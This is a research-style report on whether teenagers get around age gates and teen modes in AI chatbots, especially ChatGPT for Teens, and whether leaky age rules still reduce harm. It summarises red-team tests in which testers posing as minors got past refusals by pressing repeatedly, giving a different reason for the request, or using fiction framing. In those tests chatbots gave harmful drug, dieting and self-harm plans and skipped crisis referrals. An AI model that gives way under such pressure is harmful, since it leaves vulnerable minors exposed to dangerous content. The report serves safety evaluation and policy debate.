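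Her parents would have to persuade her to prove that she is a teenager, which would put more restrictions on her account. Even if she agreed, she might not find the option. The page directs her to "Verify age" in her settings, but according to OpenAI's age prediction page, the option doesn't appear there for accounts already identified as 18 or older. She could also try a direct link to the check, but it works only for accounts that OpenAI has made eligible.

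## Can teenagers get past the restrictions inside a teen mode?

Teenagers can probably get past the restrictions sometimes, but nobody seems to have measured how often real teenagers do it. In the most detailed simulation, chatbots that had been told the user was a teenager crossed some limits more often when the user kept pressing after a refusal. Common Sense Media's October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens mostly found that some protections failed even when nobody was trying to get around them. All the figures in this section are about AI products or the models behind them, but most come from adults or software posing as minors.

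### How a chatbot decides to refuse

The age gate on a website is ordinary code. If the recorded birthdate makes a visitor 15, the page stays closed regardless of what the visitor says. A language model has no comparable rule for most of what it shouldn't say. It writes each reply in response to the whole conversation, including the company's instructions, and its training makes it likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones it should decline. A change in wording or context can therefore change whether it refuses.

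This flexibility is partly deliberate. A question about a drug's effects may come from a pupil preparing a health-class talk or from one who plans to take the drug, and the model can't check which. If it refused both, it would be little use for homework. Fiction is similarly difficult, because plenty of novels for teenagers deal with violence and suicide. The subject of a long conversation can also shift gradually, without any single message that looks like one the model should refuse. OpenAI's rule against discussing self-harm with teenagers applies even in creative writing, but the model still has to recognise when a conversation falls under it.

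In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager and asked for ordinary film and television recommendations. They then replaced one adjective in each request with a word that had sexual overtones. Five of the models gave fewer unsuitable answers to the altered requests, mainly because they refused more often, but Gemini-3-Flash gave many more.

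Ordinary requests led to unsuitable answers more often than openly risky ones did. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave unsuitable answers to 80% of the ordinary requests, often recommending films and programmes with adult ratings, but to none of the requests about sex or substances. Asking for a film isn't an attempt to get past the restrictions, so these were failures of the safeguards. They suggest that the models react partly to alarming words instead of working out what suits a teenager. If so, a harmful request that sounds harmless could also get through. Misra and colleagues caution that changing the adjective also changes what the user is asking for, so the models may have been responding to a more serious request.

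Companies can add other layers around the model. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, instructions, interface features and classifiers, which are separate programs that sort messages into categories. Like the model, a classifier has to interpret text, so it can make mistakes. Quiet Hours, by contrast, closes the app during the hours a parent has chosen, whatever the teenager types.

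### Two tests from 2025

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) reports that testers easily got past Character.AI's protections for teenagers, but the announcement gives no success rate. It also reports that testers easily drew sexual conversations from AI companions, but not how many of those conversations took place on teenagers' accounts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT that August. Its researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and the group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders*, ChatGPT usually gave a warning and then provided detailed plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury.

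Some of these answers were safeguard failures. A researcher using the account of a fictional 13-year-old boy asked directly about getting drunk, and ChatGPT helped. In other cases ChatGPT refused at first, and the researchers circumvented the refusal by giving a different reason for wanting the information. The figure of more than half combines the two, so it doesn't measure how often giving a different reason worked.

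ChatGPT had no teen mode or parental controls at the time. After banning teenagers, Character.AI later offered them a more limited format, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The products have therefore changed a great deal since the 2025 results.

### What held and what failed in ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the new mode launched in August and half after. Its testers used accounts registered to teenagers and repeated many of the same prompts in both periods, which makes this a better test of what the mode changed than a comparison with 2025. The institute that did the work receives funding from the OpenAI Foundation, but it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now.

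Apart from the adult-registered accounts that never moved to the teen mode, the main results were these:

| Protection | Result after the launch | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing romantic and sexual role-play | Refused every direct request | Protection held |
| Refusing violent role-play | Sometimes stated a limit and then wrote the scene | Safeguard failure |
| Not acting like a friend | Often implied feelings or constant availability | Safeguard failure |
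| Directing a teenager in crisis to help | Named no hotline, professional or medical resource in 26% of cases that called for one | Safeguard failure |
| Study Hours set by a parent | Testers could leave, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment | Circumvention |
| Quiet Hours set by a parent | Closed the app, but testers found a way around it | Circumvention |
| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts, and two in wider testing | Safeguard failure, though OpenAI disputes the test |

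ChatGPT also refused romantic role-play before the new mode launched, so the refusals can't be attributed to that mode. It refused when testers openly asked for role-play or declared affection, but when they asked questions that assumed they were already in a relationship with it, it sometimes answered as their partner. This would count as circumvention if a teenager switched to such questions after a refusal. If she began with them, it would be a safeguard failure.

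Two of the invented teenagers in the alert tests, a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm and a 16-year-old with an eating disorder, tried to get around refusals by repeatedly returning to a refused question under a more innocent pretext. The assessment gives no success rate for these attempts, but it concludes that ChatGPT generally didn't provide self-harm methods, eating-restriction plans or help with hiding self-harm. That is encouraging after the 2025 results, although the two organisations used different prompts and standards.

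ChatGPT became less reliable at directing teenagers to outside help after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and for suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT also almost stopped asking follow-up questions, which could have shown whether a teenager was in immediate danger. In IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*, the institute's director, Tom Siegel, says ChatGPT should provide resources "in 100% of the cases".

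After the launch, 94% of replies encouraged the teenager to speak to a trusted adult, up from 87%. Since only 6% left this out, at least three-quarters of the replies that named no resource must still have included it. That advice may be enough for a girl with a supportive mother, but it is much less useful to one who is afraid of her father, as one of the invented teenagers was.

The teen mode may not have caused the decline in referrals. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the test can't separate the two effects. The institute also didn't measure how consistently its reviewers scored the replies.

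The study restrictions are easier to leave than parents might expect. During Study Hours, a teenager can switch back to ordinary ChatGPT within the chat. This counts as circumvention when a parent has set the hours, although OpenAI's help page accurately says that the feature sets how chats start. Study Mode also has a button that shows the answer, but pressing it isn't circumvention because OpenAI put it there.

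Homework reminders had little effect either. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of runs, yet ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them.

### The dispute over alerts to parents

To test the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then talked about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The testers hid nothing from the alert system, so if it was active, these were safeguard failures.

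OpenAI says the alerts may not have been active. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and later added this to a help page. An OpenAI spokesperson said the researchers "didn't wait long enough", according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

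The accounts linked for less than three hours can't show whether the alerts work, so the useful sample is smaller than it first appeared. The institute doesn't say how many accounts remain without them. But even a few accounts that triggered no alert are worrying given how explicit the conversations were, and a parent who had just linked an account would have had no reason to expect a delay.

The wider testing produced four alerts, two before the launch and two after, all from accounts that testers had used for weeks. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of one disclosure. The linking delay could also explain some of the difference, because the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for much longer than the new ones. To separate the two explanations, testers would need accounts that had been linked for weeks but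 used only for homework before the first disclosure.

The delay doesn't explain everything that went wrong on the older accounts. Before the launch, one alert arrived three days after the first disclosure serious enough to call for crisis help. Both alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither gave the time of the conversation. No further alerts arrived as the conversations continued.

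### What happens when a simulated teenager keeps pressing

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a teenager's persistence. The researchers ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, one language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17, and another judged the replies against 22 safety criteria.

When a chatbot set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and had the simulated teenager accept the limit in one copy and keep asking, using emotional pressure, in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so comparing them shows how much difference the pressure made.

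The researchers also ran every scenario with and without instructions that were based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles and told the chatbot that the user was a teenager. The table shows how much the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back.

| Type of failure | Increase without teen instructions | Increase with teen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
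| Giving a mental-health diagnosis | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Giving medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

An increase of 9.9 percentage points means about ten more failures in every hundred conversations where the criterion applied. The instructions reduced the effect by about two-thirds for substance misuse but only slightly for mental-health diagnoses. This report counts the extra failures as circumvention, although a distressed teenager who keeps asking what is wrong with her may not think she is getting around a restriction.

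The study's main figures mostly describe safeguard failures. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% without the instructions to 24.9% with them, though the latter rate ranged from 7.5% to 43.6% across the chatbots. These figures overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because the study counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. The instructions barely reduced some types of failure. Even with them, chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where those signs arose.

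Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and these records help explain why persistence works. In 6% of the cases examined, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but delayed or skipped a step that the criteria required, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. A model trained to be accommodating may treat a frightened teenager's refusal as an instruction.

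The results don't give a failure rate for ChatGPT for Teens. The researchers connected to the models directly, without all the classifiers and account settings of a consumer product. Clinicians compared the automated judge's ratings with their own on only 30 conversations, and some of the failures the judge recorded may be rating errors. No teenagers checked whether the simulated ones sounded real.

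Other benchmarks (standard sets of test conversations) provide less evidence about circumvention. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, simulated children aged 7 to 11. Models gave better answers when given the child's age, but quality dropped by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale over several turns. This fits the concern about long conversations, although it is evidence of safeguard failure with children younger than teenagers.

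*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in Chinese and found that even the best gave some harmful answers. Two earlier benchmarks, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) and *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also reported safety problems across many models. These results are best read as safeguard failures, because they mainly show whether a model responds suitably to a young user, not whether that user can wear down a refusal.

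A benchmark that defines harm by the model's output can give the same score to a model that produced harmful material unprompted and one that produced it only after ten attempts to get it. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examines the categories in KORA, a benchmark for ages 7 to 17, and classes those on sexual content, distress and misinformation as descriptions of the model's output.

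### What real teenagers do

The best record of real children testing a chatbot's limits comes from Singapore. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied two sets of pupils' messages to classroom chatbots, one of 282 messages and the other of 26,525. They found questions about sex and crime, insults, and racist slurs. In two cases, a pupil asked for sexual material as creative writing, and the chatbot wrote it.

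The researchers say pupils actively tested the chatbots' limits, but the share who did so is unknown because the logs don't identify individual pupils. A single pupil could have sent 50 of the messages. The logs also don't show whether pupils made the creative-writing requests to avoid a refusal. One teacher said inappropriate questions were far more common when pupils worked alone than in groups. Another said pupils who played pranks soon got bored.

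Teenagers also test restrictions for fun. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) examined young Character.AI users' posts on Discord, a chat platform. Some enjoyed provoking characters or trying to make them swear, and some complained when a villain refused to behave like one. For others, the safeguards failed without being tested. They complained that characters made romantic advances they didn't want, even when the user was playing a child.

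*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found similar failures in Reddit posts that were probably by teenagers. When users told a companion chatbot their age, sexual conversation didn't reliably stop. One user who had been placed in a restricted mode left the platform instead of trying to get around the restrictions, because the platform requested a face scan. Neither collection of posts can show how common these experiences are, since people who post about a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users.

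Surveys haven't established whether teenagers can get past the restrictions inside a teen mode. Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) found that 69% of 1,202 respondents aged 13 to 24 had met at least one AI-related risk or harm in the past year. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent all young New Zealanders. It also includes risks such as false information and scams, which have little to do with whether a young person had got a chatbot to do something it had first refused.

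The nearest figure for deliberate avoidance comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tested ChatGPT. It reports that 44% of American teenagers who use AI have had an AI tool blocked or banned, and that 59% of those, or about a quarter of all teenage AI users, switched to a personal device to get around it. Switching devices gets around a block on the whole tool, perhaps one set by a school, but a teenager who then signs in to her own ChatGPT account is still in the teen mode.

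OpenAI could produce a better estimate from its own records by counting how often teenage accounts receive a refusal, ask again and get the forbidden answer. People would have to read a sample of the conversations, because some teenagers would have asked again only to clear up a misunderstanding.

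## Do age-based rules protect minors if many get around them?

Age-based rules can protect minors even when many get around them. If 30% of minors get around a rule, it still covers the other 70%. How much harm the rule prevents depends on how much safer the restricted version is, how much danger the evaders were already in, and whether evading makes things worse for them. We don't have good estimates of these factors for any AI product. The closest evidence comes from UK and Australian social media rules, which have had mixed early results, and from the American drinking age, which seems to save lives even though many people break it.

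### A model of a leaky rule

In a made-up example, 1,000 minors use a chatbot with no age rule, and each has ten harmful conversations a year, or 10,000 in total. The company then adds a teen mode that halves harmful conversations for those who stay in it. If 300 of the minors get around it and use the chatbot as before, they still have 3,000 harmful conversations, while the other 700 have 3,500 instead of 7,000. The total falls by 35%, to 6,500.

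The teen mode prevents a smaller share of harmful conversations if the 300 evaders were at higher risk to begin with. Suppose they had been having 30 harmful conversations each. The total before the rule was 16,000, and the teen mode prevents 3,500 of them, or 22%. If evading also leads the evaders to have a fifth more harmful conversations, or 36 each, the total falls by only 11%. An increase of about 39% would cancel out the benefit to everyone else.

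In general terms, let *c* be the share of minors who evade and *e* the proportion by which the rule cuts harm for those who don't. Let *r* be the evaders' original risk divided by that of the other minors, and *m* the factor by which evading changes the evaders' risk. Total harm then falls by:

[(1 − c)e − rc(m − 1)] / (1 − c + rc)

The first term in the numerator is the harm prevented among minors the rule covers, and the second is any harm added among evaders. The denominator is total harm before the rule. In the example, c = 0.3 and e = 0.5, and r and m both start at 1. Then r rises to 3 and m to 1.2.

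| Illustrative assumptions, with e = 0.5 | 10% evade | 30% evade | 60% evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders have the same risk as others, and evading doesn't change it | 45% fall | 35% fall | 20% fall |
| Evaders have three times the risk | 38% fall | 22% fall | 9% fall |
| Evaders have three times the risk, and evading raises it by a fifth | 33% fall | 11% fall | 7% rise |
| Increase in evaders' risk that would cancel the benefit, if r = 3 | 150% | 39% | 11% |

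A low circumvention rate doesn't make a rule effective. If a teen mode cuts harm by 10% and 10% of minors evade it, total harm falls by 9% (with r and m at 1), compared with 35% for a stronger mode that 30% evade. Teenagers may have little reason to evade a weak teen mode because it changes so little.

Making a teen mode stricter can also backfire. If a stricter mode cut harm by 80% instead of 50% for the teenagers who stayed in it, but annoyed so many that 60% evaded it, total harm would fall by 32%, a slightly smaller drop than with the looser mode.

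Minors whom the software wrongly classes as adults also belong in *c*, even though they did nothing to evade the rule. The model is limited because it treats all harms as interchangeable, which they aren't, and leaves out anything useful that minors lose under the restrictions.

### Minors who weren't looking for anything

An age-based rule helps a teenager who never tries to evade it only if she would otherwise have come to harm. Such harm seems common on social media, because harmful content often reaches children who didn't search for it. Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026) found that 35% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content in their personal feeds, the most common route. Other people's comments came next at 21%, followed by online games at 13%. A platform that knows a user's age can change her feed by default, if it also recognises the harmful posts.

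An age gate may also put off children who are only mildly curious. Children in Ofcom's tracking study spent less time on pornography sites that showed a blank page until the visitor passed an age check than on those that showed images first. Ofcom considers the blank page the safest design. Some children may have left quickly to try another site, but half of those who visited pornography sites went only to ones with age checks, so many probably gave up.

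Chatbots have no feed, so what a teenager sees depends largely on what she types. But an innocent request can still get an unsuitable answer, as the tests with film recommendations showed. A good teen mode would protect her from such answers without her noticing.

We don't know whether ChatGPT for Teens reduces harm overall. Common Sense Media's before-and-after tests gave mixed results, so *e* could be positive for one kind of harm, close to zero for another and negative for a third.

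### Are evaders the minors most at risk?

Evaders may be at lower risk than other minors. Adult profiles and VPN use are more common among older teenagers, and a 17-year-old is probably better able to handle the adult version than a 12-year-old. If evaders had half the risk of other minors, the fall in the first example would be 41% instead of 35%.

Teenagers who get around the rules may need protection more than those who don't. A girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework has little reason to leave the teen mode, but a girl with an eating disorder has one if it keeps refusing to give her a diet plan. Teenagers who evade the rules may also have less support when something goes wrong. The Internet Matters survey found that children who didn't talk to their parents about their online lives were more likely to get past age checks.

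The most serious harms probably fall on a small group. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* cites an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that, each week, roughly 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. That figure covers all ages, but if it held for a million teenagers, about 1,500 of them would have such a conversation each week. If 30% of teenagers evaded the teen mode, we still wouldn't know how many of those 1,500 were among them.

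To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how children were doing before a rule began and which of them later evaded it. In Australia, eSafety may be able to do this for social media. It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the under-16 rule took effect and plans to follow up for two years, using surveys, phone tracking and administrative records. It could compare the earlier wellbeing of children who kept their accounts with that of children who lost them.

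### Does posing as an adult remove crisis help?

A teenager who poses as an adult on ChatGPT loses the alerts that a linked parent might have received. This doesn't necessarily make *m* greater than 1, because *m* compares her situation with having no rule. If the alerts exist only as part of the teen protections, losing them leaves her no worse off than if there were no rule.

A teenager who passes as an adult shouldn't lose crisis referrals where the law requires them for everyone. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes California's SB 243. The law requires companion-chatbot operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including a notice that refers the user to crisis services. Operators must also report each year how many of these notices they issued.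 Eight other states take similar approaches, according to ITIF.

A law requiring a procedure doesn't show that the procedure works. Testers could check by sending the same crisis messages from accounts registered to adults and to teenagers. Common Sense Media's before-and-after results don't provide this comparison because both sets came from teenagers' accounts.

Minors who get around an age gate are worse off than before if the company relaxes the adult version because it believes minors no longer use it. When everyone has the same chatbot, the company has a reason to keep it fairly cautious. Once it can sort users by age, it can offer adults more content, such as the erotic chats OpenAI planned. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult could then reach material that wasn't available to anyone before the age gate.

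A rule may also make parents less aware of what their children are doing. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% before the under-16 rule to 33.3% three months after it began. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have started hiding their use, while some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. In both cases, parents wouldn't know their child was on the platform if the child ran into trouble.

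British children, by contrast, seem to have become more willing to tell adults about harmful content. Ofcom found that 15% of 11- to 17-year-olds who saw such content told an adult in late 2025, up from 10% in the spring. Among girls, the figure rose from 10% to 20%. The UK duties require platforms to protect children but don't ban under-16s from having accounts, so British children may have had less to hide than Australian ones.

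### What Ofcom's tracker shows

A survey of all minors can avoid some of these problems because it includes those who get around the rules as well as those who don't. Ofcom asked 11- to 17-year-olds about the previous four weeks in March and April 2025, and again in November and December. The duties to protect children took effect in July, between the two rounds. The survey covers online services in general and has no separate results for chatbots.

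| Recalled in the past four weeks | Before the duties | After the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content from a list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types: pornography, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 30% | 31% |
| Content relating to bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

The rise from 70% to 73% could be chance. According to Ofcom's technical report on the survey, *Children’s Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, a change near 70% must exceed about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. For the second survey, researchers recruited children through their parents and asked 1,652 of them about harmful content. Allowing for sampling error, the true change was probably between a tiny fall and a rise of about six points, so a large fall in this measure is unlikely.

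That still doesn't prove the duties had no effect. Exposure might have risen further without them, and Ofcom had no comparable group of children outside the rules. The surveys also took place at different times of year, and the second came only four months after the duties began.

The headline measure is also crude. A child who saw 50 harmful posts in the first survey period and two in the second would count as exposed both times, even though her exposure had fallen by 96%.

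Bullying was the most common type of harmful content, and an age gate does little to prevent it because the bully is often another child. The law doesn't require age checks for bullying content, although Ofcom recommends them for services that allow it. The 30% and 31% for the most harmful types are a better test of age checks, and they show no improvement. The trend differed by platform. The share of children naming TikTok as a source of this content rose from 35% to 42%, while the share naming YouTube fell from 32% to 25% and the share naming Facebook fell from 30% to 23%.

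The fall in upsetting experiences, from 29% to 24%, is probably too large to be chance. Ofcom suggests it may reflect a reduction in the worst content. It doesn't prove that the duties worked, though, because the same problems with timing and the lack of a comparison group apply. Children may also have got used to content that once upset them. The question is about how children reacted, while the longer list is about what they saw, so one figure can fall while the other stays the same.

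Ofcom lists circumvention as only one of several reasons why exposure may not have fallen. Age checks may also misjudge children's ages, or protections may start too late. Moderators may miss harmful posts, and recommendation systems may keep showing them. The tracker doesn't separate these causes, so it can't be used to measure how much harm circumvention does. Ofcom says the evidence doesn't establish causation but suggests that platforms' measures aren't yet protecting children effectively.

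### Why Australia's early results are hard to read

Three months after Australia's under-16 rule began, most Australian children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the rule had not affected them. This is weak evidence against keeping children off social media, because account ownership had fallen by only about ten percentage points. The fall was small mainly because platforms hadn't asked many children to confirm their age.

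A benefit to so few children would barely change the average for all children. Suppose losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by five points on a 100-point scale. If one child in ten lost an account, the average would rise by only half a point, which a survey of about a thousand families could easily miss.

The benefit per child may be small as well. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health. A small average link can hide serious harm to a few children, but it gives no reason to expect a large improvement across the population.

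The *British Medical Journal* study that found 85% of teenagers still using the platforms also measured how often they used them. According to the radio station Central FM, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds. It rose by 9% among those over 16, who can still have accounts. If daily use would also have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds without the rule, the rule may have had more effect on them than the drop suggests. The lack of change among younger children is less encouraging, since many parents worry about them most.

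A rule can also protect minors by changing what they think is normal, an effect the simple model doesn't include. According to eSafety, the share of Australian children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. A 13-year-old may find it easier to stay off Instagram if her friends are leaving too, even if some of them keep their accounts.

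This effect is probably weaker for chatbots. Teenagers join Instagram largely because their friends are there, but a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it.

### What the drinking age can tell us

People were getting around age limits on alcohol long before AI products had them, but many studies of age checks don't measure whether the limits reduce harm. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children in digital settings and found that research on age-restricted products relied on compliance audits, which examine things like what a retailer asks for at checkout. These audits can show that a shop sold to a minor, but not whether the minor was harmed.

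*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin, 2009) compares people just below and just above the American drinking age of 21. The number of days on which people drank rose by about 21% at that age, and deaths rose by about 9%. Road accidents, suicides and deaths directly related to alcohol accounted for most of the increase in deaths. People a few weeks either side of their 21st birthday are otherwise much alike, so legal access to alcohol is the most likely cause.

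Many of the 20-year-olds in this comparison were already drinking. If evasion had made the limit useless, drinking and deaths probably would not have jumped at 21. The death figures also include people who broke the rule, so they come close to measuring total harm. This is stronger evidence for partial protection than anything from social media.

We should be careful about applying the drinking-age evidence to chatbots. An underage drinker has to find a willing seller or an older friend each time, whereas a teenager who gives ChatGPT a false birthdate may need to do so only once. Alcohol can also kill someone the first night they drink it, while the harms from a chatbot may build up over months. And the drinking age may delay some deaths at 20 rather than prevent them, so the increase in deaths at 21 doesn't measure how many lives the limit saves in the long run.

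### The argument over partial protection

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She told a US Senate subcommittee that companies should use proper age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots, which she thought would save many lives. At the same hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that AI companions shouldn't be available to children below a certain age. Their argument holds even if age checks are imperfect, because keeping just half of the at-risk children away from a dangerous product would spare some families a loss like Garcia's.

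Existing law also tolerates some evasion. British pornography sites must ensure that children can't "normally" see their content. Lueks and colleagues likewise want age checks to make forbidden access at least substantially harder, without disproportionate side effects. They write that German law has set stricter standards for more dangerous content for more than 20 years. Providers must put hardcore pornography behind a strict identity check, but they can use lighter measures, such as late-night scheduling, for material that is merely unsuitable for younger children.

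Critics say the benefits are too small or the drawbacks too large. Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, told Central FM that the study in the *British Medical Journal* suggests Australia's rule hasn't made any meaningful difference to the time teenagers spend on high-risk sites. That is a fair criticism of the rule's first months, but a weaker argument against age limits that platforms actually enforce.

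Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. His colleague Alexis Hancock doubts that cryptographic methods solve this, because companies can still combine other signals to build a profile of someone. If they are right, adults lose privacy to a check that a determined teenager can avoid. The model doesn't account for this loss, which is harder to justify when many minors get around the check.

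ITIF opposes both age checks for all users and bans on minors using chatbots. It cites a 2025 Stanford study that found one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental-health advice, and points out that much of the United States has too few mental-health professionals. A ban could therefore remove help as well as harm. That loss would fall on teenagers who obey the ban, including lonely ones who confide in a chatbot, because those who lie about their age could keep using it.

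The objection applies more strongly to a ban than to a teen mode, which still lets a teenager ask for help. But a ban may prevent more harm. Suppose a ban removes all the chatbot's harm for minors who obey it, and half of minors evade it. If evaders face the same risk as other minors and evading doesn't change it, total harm falls by 50%, compared with 35% for the teen mode in the first example. If evaders instead start with three times the risk and evading raises it by a fifth, the ban cuts harm by 10% and the teen mode by 11%. The ban's advantage would also shrink if teenagers who obeyed it moved to a worse chatbot. So Garcia and ITIF could agree on how many teenagers would lie about their age and still disagree about whether a ban is worthwhile.

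## Who is liable when a minor gets around an age gate?

Liability depends on which law applies. Under the US children's privacy law, a chatbot company that asks for a birthdate usually owes no special duty to a ten-year-old who claims to be 19, unless it learns her real age. The company has a weaker excuse under UK pornography rules, which require a stronger check than a stated birthdate. In product-liability cases, courts look mainly at whether the company designed its product safely. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI on that basis, but no reported ruling settles whether a minor's evasion excuses the company.

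### The liability-shifting argument

The suspicion that age rules mainly protect companies rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The company asks users for their age.
2. A minor lies.
3. The law, or the company's contract with its users, treats the lie as the truth.
4. The company's duties to minors don't apply, so the minor's family bears the cost of any harm.

The first two steps are common online, although the surveys of false birthdates didn't report on chatbots separately. These steps don't occur in every case, since some chatbots never ask for an age, and a teenager who gets a harmful answer in teen mode may have given their real age.

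The third and fourth steps depend on the rules. The term "shifting" liability is also slightly misleading, because neither the laws discussed here nor Australia's reasonable-steps rule penalises a minor for lying. If the company escapes liability, the family usually goes without compensation. The minor can still be blamed, however, if the company argues in court that he caused his own injury by breaking its rules.

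### What a company has to know

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children, and other services if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has advised general-audience services that they may rely on the birthdate a user enters, even if it is false. If the service later learns that the user is under 13, it must then meet COPPA's requirements for that user.

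A company can't rely on the birthdate a user enters if it has clear evidence that the user is a child. The FTC considers willful disregard of such evidence a form of actual knowledge, so the company is still responsible. But the FTC has declined to adopt a constructive knowledge standard, which would cover what a company should have known. A company can therefore know that thousands of children lie about their age without having actual knowledge about any one of them.

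COPPA also does nothing for a 15-year-old, and it regulates the collection of data, not what a chatbot tells a child.

Since October 2025, Colorado's privacy law has required companies to use reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to any user they know is under 18 or whose age they willfully disregard. They also need consent for certain uses of a minor's data, such as targeted advertising. The law doesn't require age verification, and a company that makes a commercially reasonable estimate of a user's age isn't liable if the estimate is wrong.

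"Willful disregard" has no generally accepted definition. Florida's attorney general drafted one for that state's privacy law. It says a company willfully disregards a child's age if the facts should have made the company question the child's age and it didn't then carry out reasonable age verification. The company would have to investigate suspicious accounts, but it wouldn't have to check everyone.

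The table shows roughly how each standard would treat a 12-year-old who tells a service she is 19.

| Standard | She leaves no other clue | She often mentions being in middle school |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge (COPPA) | No duty | A duty if the company knows, or ignores clear evidence |
| Willful disregard (Colorado) | No duty | Probably a duty, depending on how courts read the phrase |
| Constructive knowledge | A duty only if a reasonable company would have discovered her age | Very likely a duty |
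| Duty to check (UK pornography rules) | The company is in breach if it relied on her stated age | The company is in breach for the same reason |

### Does a company know what its chatbot has read?

The middle-school case is hard to apply to chatbots. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13, it repeated the age correctly, but their accounts stayed in the adult version. If an employee had held those conversations, OpenAI would struggle to deny that it knew. But a language model wrote the replies, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI saw them.

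A case filed in October 2026 may raise this question. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died by suicide that April, allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about life and death despite being aware that he was 15, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had his age on record if his account held his real birthdate, but if he had only mentioned his age in a chat, OpenAI could argue that the company itself didn't know.

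That argument seems weak under a willful-disregard standard. OpenAI already uses general conversation topics to predict age, so it would have to explain why its software can use a question about homework but not a plain statement of age. Its argument is stronger if Mathias mentioned his age only once. COPPA wouldn't have helped him, since he was over 12 when he died.

### Two California laws, two ways of knowing

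California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Its crisis procedure, described in the previous section, applies to users of any age, but its further duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology, lists those duties as reminders every three hours to take a break, notices that the chatbot isn't human, and limits on sexual content.

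A 15-year-old who passes as an adult is therefore still covered by the crisis procedure but loses the other protections. The argument is partly right about this law. The law also lets people sue if a violation injures them, so a family whose son posed as an adult could still have a claim if the operator had no crisis procedure.

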